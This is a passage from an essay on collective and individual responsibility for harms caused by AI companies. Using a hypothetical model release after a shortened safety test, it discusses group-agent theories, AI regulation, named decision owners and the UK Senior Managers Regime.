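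It would also be odd to excuse companies because they don't blame themselves. On one influential theory, an agent is responsible only if it sees itself as a fair target for blame. A person who refuses to see herself that way suffers a serious loss, because she cuts herself off from other people. Collins and de Haan point out that many organisations would not care about being cut off, and that some could profit from never accepting responsibility. If the theory applied to them, the worst offenders could escape blame by denying that they deserved any.

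Fines on a company can fall on innocent people. As the comparison with a prisoner's children showed, this doesn't make the company innocent, but it does matter when choosing a penalty. Shareholders who would have profited from a reckless release can't easily complain about sharing its costs, but the evaluator who loses her bonus can, and so can customers if the company raises its prices. List suggests restrictions on what a company may do as well as fines on its assets. A regulator could bar the company in the release example from releasing new models until outsiders had checked its testing. Staff might still lose money, but the penalty would directly address the practice that failed.

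Some critics accept that companies are fit to be held responsible but see no use in blaming them, since civil courts can compensate victims without assigning guilt. List and Pettit reply that holding an organisation responsible could give its members a reason to set up the checks that would make it responsible. They compare this to the way parents often treat teenagers as slightly more responsible than they are, in the hope that they will become so. A philosophical argument can't establish that people in organisations would respond this way.

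### The company in law

The law has long held companies liable, even though philosophers disagree about whether companies have minds. In many countries an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. This vicarious liability normally requires that an employee did something wrong. Criminal law has often been more demanding. In the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, an official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but according to a commentator quoted by List, the courts could not give that finding any weight because they had to find a liable individual. Britain changed the law in 2007, so that an organisation can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the failure.

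The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a model, which is usually a company. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them by up-to-date methods and reduce any serious risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is close to the operating restrictions that List has in mind.

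Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". This wording attributes to companies the kind of mental state that Velasquez says they cannot have. A lawyer can use these words without believing that companies have minds, and Thompson, who blames only individuals, accepts financial sanctions on organisations. But under this wording, if the company in the release example had made nobody responsible for checking that its tests ran in full, the Commission could argue that the company was negligent without first proving that the training lead was. It could do so even if the model had harmed no one, because the offence is the breach of duty.

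California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, holds companies responsible for keeping their own promises. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes the internal governance for carrying it out. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company doesn't follow its framework, fails to report a serious safety incident or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In the release example, a shortened test could be a violation if the published framework had promised the full one, but it might not be if the framework was vague about testing.

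Neither law goes as far as List's licensing proposal, since both let a company train a powerful model without first proving that it is organised well enough to answer for the model. The Californian penalty is also small. It is capped at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

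## The view that members share in the company's responsibility

Even if the company in the release example was at fault, it doesn't follow that everyone who works there did wrong. When a woman covers her face with her hands, her left foot is part of someone who has covered her face, but the foot hasn't covered anything. The philosopher Stephanie Collins uses a comparison like this in *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?* to distinguish belonging to an organisation that does wrong from doing wrong oneself. It therefore takes a further argument to show that members share in the company's responsibility.

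Defenders of group agents have offered several accounts of how members share in a company's responsibility. These accounts start from the fact that a company can apologise, pay or change its testing only if particular people do these things for it. A member's share is the part of the group's responsibility that they bear because of their place in the group, in addition to any blame for personal faults. On any view, the training lead must answer for the shortened test. If members also have shares, the lead must answer to some degree for the release too, and perhaps so must colleagues who never saw the test.

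### Designers, members and enactors

List and Pettit distinguish three capacities in which a person may be responsible for what a group does. Designers set up the group's way of making decisions or have the power to change it. Members belong to the group and go along with its decisions. Enactors carry out the group's actions.

All seven people in the release example are members, and so is the company's receptionist. The seven are also enactors, since the company tested, evaluated, reviewed, scheduled and approved the model through them. They differ most in their roles as designers. The chief executive could have changed the whole release procedure, while the evaluator probably designed nothing. The committee members could perhaps have changed their own rules, for instance by requiring proof that a test ran in full. The head of product is a designer if the release calendar leaves no time for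 longer tests, and so is the training lead if the team has come to treat shortened tests as normal.

Sometimes the people who designed a group's procedures left long ago. Collins imagines a university committee whose votes conflict like those of List's three judges. Majorities find a lecturer good enough at teaching, research and service, but all three members vote against giving him a permanent post. A rule that they discuss the case before voting would have prevented this injustice, but nobody on the committee can change its constitution, which others wrote decades ago. If the members all judged the evidence carefully and voted honestly, they are hard to fault as designers or enactors, so any responsibility they bear has to come from being members.

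### What membership requires

In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, Collins argues that a group's duty gives its members duties too. If a group has a duty to see to it that X happens, each member has a duty to use her role, as appropriate, to get the group to assign jobs that would make X very likely if enough people did them. Once those jobs exist, each member has a duty to use her role with the aim of bringing about X.

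If X is "the full safety test runs before release", the company in the release example may have failed at the beginning, by giving nobody the job of making sure the test ran. The membership duty was to get the company to create that job. Any of the seven could have proposed it, even if their contracts didn't mention it. Collins makes the same point about a university that ought to sell its fossil fuel investments. Her contract doesn't mention the subject, but she still has some duty to use her position to push the university towards selling.

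These duties cover only what a member can do by using her role, so a neighbour who could persuade the university just as well has no membership duty to do so. A lecturer who sabotaged her own teaching to force the sale would not be doing her duty as a member either, though she might have other reasons to do it. Weightier duties can also override membership duties. For some people, such as the receptionist, membership duties may require only checking that there is nothing to do.

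"Do your job" would be too vague a substitute, especially for the people with the most power. Collins gives the example of a prime minister, whose role is open to many interpretations. A chief executive's role is much the same. If she has to make sure that tests run in full, she at least knows what she is supposed to achieve.

Members can fail in several ways. They may be careless or malicious. Those who set up the procedures may have included no back-up for when others are careless. Or a member may reasonably but wrongly believe there is no point in acting. Collins imagines that Starbucks has a duty to make sure its coffee growers earn a decent wage, and that Sam is one of its executives. Sam might do nothing because she expects her colleagues to do nothing, or expects a very competent colleague, Ellie, to take care of it. If her belief is reasonable but wrong, she has failed in her duty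 but isn't to blame. Collins compares her to someone who doesn't try to save a drowning child because he reasonably but wrongly thinks he would drown too.

Collins thinks that whenever a group fails in a duty, some member has also failed in a duty, though perhaps blamelessly. The group's failure can also create new duties. After the harm in the release example, even members who did nothing wrong might have to find out why the committee never asked about the test, and press for a procedure that requires it to ask.

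### Taking part without making a difference

If a committee member is right that the other two would have outvoted her, she was not pivotal, because her choice did not change the outcome. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks she may be accountable anyway. According to his complicity principle, people who intentionally take part in a wrong others do, or a harm others cause, are accountable for what they all do together, "independently of the actual difference" each makes.

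Pauer-Studer (2018) explains the reasoning in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. People who act together have what Kutz calls participatory intentions, meaning that each intends to do her part in something the group is doing. If two friends are shopping for a picnic and one buys wine while the other buys cheese, each is the exclusive author of her own purchase and an inclusive author of the picnic, because she is one of the people who can say "we did it". Since she shares the goal, what the others do towards it also expresses her will.

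Kutz applies this to the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes an airman who might truthfully say that he had no effect on the number of people killed. He still has a moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks, and there would be something wrong with him if he didn't care what had happened. His obligations include regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war.

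Two of Kutz's other cases are closer to the release example. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines. Even if he doubts the company's aims, he is complicit because he keeps working with it. In the other, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology with likely military uses, in research funded by the Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the department's larger project.

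Much depends on how people describe what they are doing. The head of product intended to launch a product on a certain date, not to release a badly tested model. Pauer-Studer points out that people who face blame tend to choose a flattering description, and that some deceive themselves into believing it. She therefore doubts that Kutz can refute them by appealing to their psychology. She instead asks whether the description is coherent, given the rules and aims of their institution. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but someone who rejects the rules that define the game is not. By this test, the head of product could not say "I only set dates" if everyone in the company knew that the date determined how much testing a model got.

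Other critics doubt that taking part is enough. Reagle's *What is complicity?* summarises the rival view of the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin that complicity requires an act that could contribute causally to the wrong. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others later do with it, even though she takes no part in it. On their account, someone who only tolerates a wrong or associates with the wrongdoer is not complicit. The committee members would still be complicit, because any of their votes might have mattered, but the receptionist would not.

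Atenasio (2018), in *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, finds no compelling reason why intending to take part should make one person responsible for what another does. He argues instead that people share blame for what others do on their behalf if they have authorised it, expressly or tacitly. In a company, this would tend to shift responsibility towards senior people, because the chief executive authorises the training lead to run tests, but the lead does not normally authorise the chief executive to sign a release.

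### Pettit's claim about behaviour

Pettit also gives a practical reason for holding companies responsible. People who act through a company often have partial excuses. They may not know about the harm, may reasonably think they can't prevent it, or may be under pressure from colleagues. These excuses can be genuine, which may leave a responsibility gap, where nobody answers for part of the harm unless the company does. Anyone who foresees this gap and wants to do something profitable and harmful has an incentive to do it through a company, and to organise the work so that everyone involved has an excuse. Holding the company responsible removes this advantage, because a penalty no longer depends on finding an individual who has no excuse.

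His developmental argument, which underlies the comparison with teenagers, is that blaming a company can prompt its members to set up better checks. The argument applies even if no one is trying to escape blame. Well-meaning members of a badly organised company might respond to the blame by adding a check on whether tests have run in full.

Both arguments depend on how members react, since someone has to change the company's testing procedures after a fine. The incentive argument holds only if people fear the penalty enough to change what they do. The developmental argument holds only if people care whether the company deserves its reputation and have enough influence to improve the company.

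### What would have to be true in an AI company?

For this to work in an AI company, members have to learn of the risks, be able to change procedures, and expect to share in any penalty. In the release example, the committee didn't know that the test had been shortened, so its members couldn't object, though fear of a penalty might have made them ask about the test. Anthropic's practice of giving its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees should help members learn of risks, but they can learn from a report only what its drafters found out.

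Fewer people have power over procedures than have the relevant knowledge. Under the frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI, a few senior people decide on releases, and an evaluator who wants a stricter rule has to persuade them. She may well end up in Sam's position. If every evaluator expects management to ignore her, none of them will propose the rule, even if management would have given in had they all proposed it together. The company would need a way to get such proposals to someone who has to reply.

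The cost to an individual employee may also be small. Suppose she owns one ten-thousandth of the company. The largest penalty under the Californian law, $1 million, would take about $100 off the value of her stake. If an early release makes the company worth $50 million more, she gains $5,000. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million, or $30,000 for her. Even then, she should expect to gain money from the early release unless she puts the chance of the fine above one in six. If she demanded a longer test, she alone would bear the consequences of annoying her colleagues, while most of the savings from avoiding a fine would go to other shareholders.

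Members can bear the burden in other ways, for example by feeling ashamed of where they work. In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, Collins argues that members are physical parts of an organisation, and that the organisation can literally feel guilt when they feel guilty in their roles, much as a motorcycle gets its colour from its parts. Even someone who doubts this can accept that ashamed employees have a motive to change their company.

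Pettit's arguments would be weaker if AI agents did these jobs. An AI agent in the evaluator's place would have had no bonus to lose and might not have understood why the harm mattered. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that a group of people and AI agents is culpable for an action only if it was able to apply an understanding of moral matters to that action. This requires people to play an appropriate part in producing the action. Otherwise the group may not be culpable, however bad the action. If he is right, the people who design a company have to consider which jobs must stay with people, as well as which ones AI can do.

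### Must people answer for what they opposed?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some individualists think collective responsibility is unfair and violates the principles of individual responsibility. The evaluator reported a warning sign, and in the version of the example with the conflicting votes, B and C thought the model was unfit for release. It seems wrong to give them a share of the responsibility for a decision that they tried to prevent or never agreed with.

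Collins thinks dissenters can avoid doing wrong only if they use their roles to disavow what the company did. An employee acts within her role when the company's procedures authorize what she does, and because of her role when the role is her reason for doing it. If both are true, her action also counts, in one respect, as the company's. So if her role leaves her room to object to a wrongful release and she says nothing, the company in that respect fails to disown the release, and her silence is a new wrong, separate from the release.

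Collins compares a company to Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to betray Jim, a man escaping from slavery, but tears up the letter he wrote to do so. His mistaken belief is still a fault in him after he has done the right thing. Likewise, an employee's objection is a good feature of a company that has done the wrong thing, even if the model is already in use and nobody changes their mind.

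Collins says that citizens have to disavow their state's wrongs publicly, because private thoughts are not part of a citizen's role. Similarly, an employee would presumably need to raise an objection that the company has to record, such as a dissent in the committee's minutes. The evaluator's warning may not qualify, because a result with caveats is evidence and doesn't show whether she opposed the release. Going to a journalist probably wouldn't qualify either. Collins thinks a lecturer who strikes over her workload acts because of her role but not within it, and a leak looks similar. Leaking could still be the right thing to do for other reasons.

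How much a dissenter must risk depends on how serious the wrong is, though Collins admits she can't say exactly how much. People whose roles leave no room for objection are exempt, as are those who could have discovered the wrong only through great sacrifice. But a narrow role doesn't excuse someone who took an active part in the wrong, or who joined or stayed knowing the organisation would probably do wrong. That last condition could count against people who take jobs at AI companies because they already believe the technology is dangerous. Many would say they joined to make it safer, and whether this excuses them depends on whether they use their roles to do so.

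Kutz is less forgiving. In his example, an engineer who has doubts about the company is still complicit because he keeps designing modules for it. If B records her dissent on Monday and helps prepare the release on Tuesday, she has met Collins's demand to disavow it, but on Kutz's view she is still taking part. Kutz seems right about this, because her objection can show that she doesn't endorse the release without undoing the help she then gives.

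### How large is a share?

We can't use Kutz's principle to work out how large each member's share of responsibility is, because it makes accountability independent of the difference anyone made. Collins does better by dividing the members implicated in a wrong into enactors, endorsers and omitters, and by considering how divided work and hierarchy affect how involved they were. The costs of putting the wrong right should then fall on members in proportion to their involvement. This answers Thompson's complaint that blaming the organisation leaves its members either all equally to blame or all excused.

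Collins also argues that members who had no part in a wrong may still have to bear some of the cost if they benefited from it or are well placed to repair the relationships it damaged. Someone who joined the company a week after the release might lose part of her bonus on these grounds without being blamed for anything. The theory still has no rule for weighing, say, a chief executive's failure to ask a question against a training lead's decision to cut a test, so its users have to judge how much influence should count.

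### If everyone has a share

People who share responsibility for everything their company does may come to feel no responsibility for it. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for the tendency to feel or act less responsible when others could also act. If this tendency is strong enough, Pettit's policy could backfire, because each member would think the company's guilt was for others to deal with.

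One reply is that a person's share of responsibility needn't shrink as the group grows. Kutz's principle makes each participant accountable for the whole of what they do together, so adding a fourth member to the safety committee would not reduce what the other three have to answer for. The principle may be sound, but people can still feel that their part is small.

Collins's membership duties are more helpful because they tell people to do something specific with their roles. Even so, Sam can neglect hers because she thinks Ellie will take care of things, and the more colleagues she has, the more reasonable that belief becomes. Collins's remedy is to organise the group so that the work doesn't depend on such guesses. In her example of a beach rescue, a team of lifeguards makes sure that Sandy will drag the boat to the water if Sandra doesn't. This works only if Sandra knows that the boat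 is her job and Sandy knows that she is the back-up.

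## The view that each decision needs one named owner

Collins's lifeguards can rely on each other because Sandra knows the boat is her job. Some people want every important decision in a company to be as clearly assigned, with one named person as its decision owner. This is a way of organising a company, not a theory of who deserves blame, so both individualists and people who believe in group agents could adopt it.

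### A record made before the decision

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose such a system for AI companies. They worry that people give away control of AI systems one delegation at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse. Their remedy is a decision record that staff fill in before anyone acts on the decision. It lists who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone can still stop or undo it. Staff later add what happened.

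The owner has to be senior enough for naming them to be meaningful. The challenger should be someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that names the owner. The challengers' names would stay with the supervisor, so that a junior employee could object safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this protection to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment.

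In the release example, the record would list the evaluator as a source of evidence and the chief executive as the owner. The space for challenges would probably be blank, which might have led someone to ask why nobody had objected to a model with a warning sign. But a record of the release alone would not have included the shortened test. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want records of the earlier ones too, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

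It is hard to decide which decisions need a named owner. If every change to a test needs an owner and a challenger, staff will soon fill in the forms without thinking, but if only major changes need them, the rule will miss modest cuts to testing that are in line with past practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues let each sector define which decisions are consequential.

After a seriously bad outcome, a public review would identify the decision's owner. The reviewers would judge how she made the decision rather than its outcome, asking whether she disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. This is meant to keep owners from avoiding hard decisions, as a surgeon judged by his death rate might refuse very sick patients.

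Companies could easily endorse all this and change nothing, so Rosenbacke and colleagues set a test for any public answer about who is in control. The answer must include a named person (not a committee or a job title), a date when the arrangement takes effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never stopped anything can still pass by admitting it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, since a high count of stops could reflect either vigilance or poor work earlier on.

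Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it mostly with a list of fifty older institutions, from the football referee to the minister's countersignature on a king's orders. They present these as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would suit AI. They also disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

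### Why a whole team can escape blame

Managers often say that making a whole team responsible makes nobody responsible. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024; published in *Management Science* in 2025) presents a mathematical model of when this is true.

In the model, a manager gives a team a target. She promises each member a reward, such as a bonus or her backing for a promotion, and announces who is formally responsible. Success needs effort from at least two people, and effort is costly to whoever makes it. The members get the chance to take charge one at a time, in random order. Whoever takes charge starts work and asks the others for help. Anyone who refuses pays a social cost, which is higher the harder the leader works and the more influence she has. A member's payoff is therefore

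*b* − *c* − *s*

where *b* is the reward she ends up with, *c* is the cost of her effort, and *s* is the social cost of refusing to help, which is zero if she helped or nobody asked her.

In Li and Schnedler's model, team members can see what their colleagues do, but the manager sees only whether the team met its target. If it didn't, she can withhold rewards, but she dislikes punishing anyone who wasn't really responsible. A member counts as really responsible if that member's choice made failure certain and others could have expected a different choice. At most one member can fit this definition, because once one member has made failure certain, nobody can expect the others to prevent it.

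Suppose that wrongly punishing someone costs the manager *k*. She will withhold a promised reward *b* only if

*P* > 1 − *b*/*k*

where *P* is the probability she gives to that person's being really responsible. If three people share responsibility for a safety test, each reward is worth £10,000 and a wrongful punishment costs her the equivalent of £25,000, she has to be more than 60 per cent sure.

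Suppose nobody takes charge of the test. The first two people to decline don't make failure certain, because the third might still accept. Only the third could be really responsible, but the manager can't tell who declined last. She can see at most a one-third chance that any one of them was responsible, so she pays all three. They can predict this, so none of them has a reason to take charge. Li and Schnedler call this reputation free riding, since the manager's uncertainty about the others protects each member.

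The problem arises even though the members can coordinate perfectly well, so confusion is not the cause. A manager without scruples could prevent it by withholding everyone's reward whenever the team fails, as the economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982.

### Why the others need protection

Naming one person solves the problem only if the company's rules protect the other two team members from any penalty. Their rewards are then guaranteed, so they have no reason to take charge, but they will still help if asked because refusing would be unpleasant. The named member knows that no colleague will take charge instead. If the team fails, the manager knows who was responsible, so her threat to withhold that person's reward is credible, and the named member gets the work done.

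Without the protection, the announcement makes no difference. The manager could still punish any of the three, so any of them might have had a reason to take charge, and she would be as unsure as before. This result is odd because the rule forbids something she didn't want to do anyway.

The owner also needs influence over the rest of the team. If no member can persuade the others to do enough, the team fails no matter whom the manager names. If only one member can, that person is responsible in practice even without the title, as long as the manager can punish them. Naming an owner therefore matters most when several members could persuade the others.

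This contradicts the advice to give every member a share in the company's responsibility, at least if having a share means risking a penalty. On that view, the head of product and the committee members should all expect to lose something if the release goes wrong. In the model, they know that a scrupulous manager who could punish any of them will punish none.

The conflict is weaker when the penalty comes from outside. A regulator can fine the company without identifying the employee at fault, and every shareholder bears part of the fine. This is close to Holmström's scheme, though the loss to each employee may be too small to matter. Someone who believes each member bears a share of the responsibility could also object that Li and Schnedler exclude shared responsibility by definition. Seven people contributed to the release, and it is hard to believe that at most one of them could be responsible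 just because only one made the harm certain.

The model fits safety work imperfectly in other ways. It assumes that the manager always learns whether the team succeeded, but a company that skimps on a safety test will usually see no harm and may conclude that the test was adequate. It also assumes that effort reliably produces success. Li and Schnedler think their main results hold with some randomness, but naming an owner then works only if luck has a limited effect on the outcome and the manager accepts that she will occasionally blame someone who wasn't responsible. Neither condition is safe to assume when the failure is a rare catastrophe.

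Protecting everyone except the owner from all blame would also protect the training lead, who let others assume that the test had run in full. The model can't address this conduct, because the manager never sees what individuals did. A decision record would let her see some of it. The company could then punish someone for concealing a cut, while still protecting everyone except the owner from blame for the outcome. This seems the most sensible way to combine the two proposals, though the model doesn't show that it would work.

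### Senior managers in British banks

The main working precedent is the United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The commission argued in its 2013 report that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. It is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

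The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the rules, which cover chief executives, heads of finance and operations, and the chairs of boards and their main committees. One or both regulators must approve these people before they start. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together. Some duties, such as overseeing outsourcing and whistleblowing, must always belong to a senior manager.

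Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and to delegate properly, much as Thompson expects a competent official to guard against common failures. They aren't automatically at fault when something goes wrong. Each year, the firm must certify that staff below them whose jobs carry significant risk are fit for the work. Basic conduct rules cover almost everyone else.

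The regime therefore names owners without giving their colleagues the immunity that Li and Schnedler's model requires. The regulators can do without that immunity because they can investigate what each person did, which the manager in the model cannot do.

### Has the regime made bankers more careful?

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) surveyed 140 firms about the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Of those who replied, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. About 70 per cent of the PRA's own supervisors said it helped them hold individuals to account.

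These figures are self-reported, and the senior managers were answering a regulator that approves their appointments. The PRA itself advised caution for this reason. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the institutions concerned. The managers' incentive to please the regulator is a bigger problem than the sample size, because a modest sample can still be representative, and a larger one would not have removed the incentive.

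A separate survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, provides somewhat better evidence, because employees have less reason than managers to overstate how well managers behave. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. But the mix of people in the survey was changing, and nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the regime.

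More objective measures are less encouraging. Firms must tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, they reported 16 such cases involving senior managers, across some 7,850 senior positions. Between 2014 and 2018, firms also reported nearly 400 incidents that had led them to cut someone's variable pay. The PRA's separate rules on pay already encouraged such cuts, however, and it could not confirm that the regime had added to them.

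The regulators have rarely imposed penalties. The FCA had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers by September 2020. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported in 2024 that the total since 2017 had reached 68, with 35 closed and only two people receiving final notices, the formal decisions that conclude a case. The FCA was also opening fewer cases, with 12 in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the part of 2024 that its figures cover. According to HSF Kramer (2024), a law firm, the FCA had closed 32 cases against senior managers since the start of 2022 and taken action in two.

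The best-known penalty is the fine that Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, received in 2018. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* puts it at more than £642,430. Staley had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter, so the case concerned his own conduct and not a failure by people he was supposed to supervise. It is therefore weak evidence of whether a regulator would punish the chief executive in the release example for failing to ask about a test.

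A low number of penalties doesn't necessarily mean that the regime has failed. In Li and Schnedler's model, the manager never has to carry out her threat, because the owner does the work. But the owner does it because she is certain to carry out the threat, and a senior manager who knew the FCA's record might doubt that the FCA would act. To tell whether penalties are rare because named managers are careful or because their failures are rarely penalized, we would need to know how many serious failures happened in areas they owned, and the enforcement counts don't include that.

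### A lighter regime

The government and the regulators want to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), which follows a consultation that began in July 2025, proposes removing the annual certification of less senior staff from the statute. Firms could also make some senior appointments by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The government would repeal the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and leave the matter to the regulators' rules.

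These changes need an Act of Parliament. The regulators have already made other changes under their existing powers, and most of those took effect on 24 April 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA expected to consult on a second phase later in the year.

Most of the complaints in the consultation were about paperwork. Large firms said that thousands of annual assessments took up managers' time and produced certificates of little value. Firms of all kinds objected to updating statements of responsibilities for minor or temporary changes. An AI company that kept a decision record for every upstream choice could expect similar complaints.

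Some of the 58 respondents also warned that having too few senior roles could leave some risks without an owner or put too much responsibility on the people who remained. This is a problem for any system of named owners. If one person owns every decision in a company, it is clear who is responsible, but that person can't know enough about each decision.

### Named roles in AI companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is probably the closest equivalent in AI. But the officer shares the judgement on each Risk Report with the chief executive, so the most important decision has two owners. OpenAI leaves the final decision to its "leadership". Because that is a group, it would not pass the test in *Who Can Say No?* unless OpenAI named the leader who made the decision.

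Both companies do better on the requirement that someone has used the power to call a stop, since OpenAI has paused training and Anthropic has postponed it. To pass the whole test, they would also have to name the people who made those decisions and publish a figure, such as the number of release plans that changed after a challenge.

The larger difference from banking is that regulators can fine a bank's senior manager or bar her from the industry, while the Responsible Scaling Officer answers to the company, which appointed the officer and can rewrite the policy that created the post. California's law does little to change this, because its penalties fall on the company.

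Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the promise but think the comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay and can order it to act. As far as they can see, no AI company has said who outside the company could stop anything it does.

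The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't fill this gap. According to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee it. A company could have the controls, the auditor and the committee without making any one person the owner of a release. The auditor could ask who the owner was, and the committee could insist on an answer, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to compel one.

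### Owners without power

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the system. Elish named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and the technology is protected. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots misread what was happening. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although reliance on automation had left them with little practice for such a situation.

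An AI company could turn a decision owner into a moral crumple zone by appointing her after it had fixed the release date, or by making one employee answer for the work of hundreds of AI agents. Both arrangements would be unfair under Persson and Hedlund's principle that responsibility has to come with influence. They would also be useless according to Li and Schnedler's model, in which naming someone who can't get others to act doesn't improve the result.

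The obvious reply is to give owners real authority and check that they have it. The test in *Who Can Say No?* therefore requires a stop that someone has used or tested. If the owner in the release example had once delayed a launch and kept her job, her colleagues would have some reason to believe she could do it again. The British regime deals with the problem by placing its heaviest duties on people who are already senior.

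A senior person may have authority over a decision without understanding it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that people can't stop what they can't see, and that a record doesn't help if a system acts faster than a person can respond. They would treat letting such a system run as an irreversible decision, to be taken only if two people approve it in advance. So even supporters of named ownership don't want to rely on one person for the most dangerous choices.

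They propose a register in which each ordinary AI agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though they call the figure rough because a seller of control tools commissioned it. The expiry date may be the most useful part, since it limits how long an agent can run if its owner forgets about it. It doesn't help an owner who has too many agents to watch, and who could still become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent.

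### Fear and scapegoats

Personal exposure can also make people's decisions worse. An owner who expects a review may choose whatever is easiest to defend. In an AI company, this could mean delaying a doubtful release, which would often be good, but it could also mean commissioning reports to protect herself or keeping bad news from reaching her in writing. Reviewing how she decided makes her less likely to avoid bad news only if the reviewers also ask what she should have found out. British senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps covers this, at least on paper.

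Fear could also keep good people from taking the job. Several firms told HM Treasury that individual accountability deters candidates from abroad, particularly from the United States. But in the PRA's evaluation six years earlier, most firms said the regime had not stopped them from recruiting people with the skills they needed.

The worry about scapegoats is more serious. If the company in the release example had named the chief executive as owner, it could dismiss her after the harm, announce that it had held someone to account, and keep the schedule that had pressured the training lead. The others might also take less care beforehand, knowing that the blame would fall on her.

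Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a decision record preserves the names of the people who supplied evidence and raised objections, so an investigator can identify them as well as the owner who signed it. They also want the review to cover the conditions in which the owner made the decision. The company can still be responsible when a decision has a named owner. The PRA regards individual accountability and the board's collective responsibility as complementary, and most of the firms it surveyed agreed.

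These safeguards work only if whoever reads the record has no interest in blaming the first person named in it and looking no further. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that even then, a complex failure will not always trace back to one decision or person, however good the record is.

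## Whether blame is left over when every individual's share is counted

Suppose the people investigating the release example have a complete record and no interest in protecting anyone. They might still find seven modest faults and one enormous harm. People who believe in group agents think there can be real blame left over, which the company has to bear because no individual deserves it. Individualists think either that no blame is left over or that the investigators have overlooked somebody.

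The argument for a responsibility gap starts from a grave harm that people could have prevented. Each contributor was only slightly at fault or had a good excuse, and slight faults don't add up to grave blame, however many there are. So unless the company is responsible, some of the blame the harm seems to call for falls on nobody. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that many of the best-known examples are large disasters caused by people, and that some philosophers deny that such gaps exist or need a response.

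One weak point is the assumption that blame should match harm. A driver who glances at her radio and kills a child may be only slightly at fault, but nobody concludes that there must be a second wrongdoer. So the argument needs more than a mismatch between fault and harm. The harm must also be one that a sensibly organised group would have prevented, so that calling it bad luck would excuse the group too easily. The release example seems to meet this condition, because one question would have exposed the shortened test. An individualist will reply that somebody had a duty to organise the company better.

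### Who could have prevented the harm?

Logicians and game theorists have studied the narrower question of whether a way of making decisions can lead to a harm that no individual could have prevented. Many use the idea of counterfactual responsibility, under which a person is responsible for a harm if he or she could at some point have prevented it, whatever the others did.

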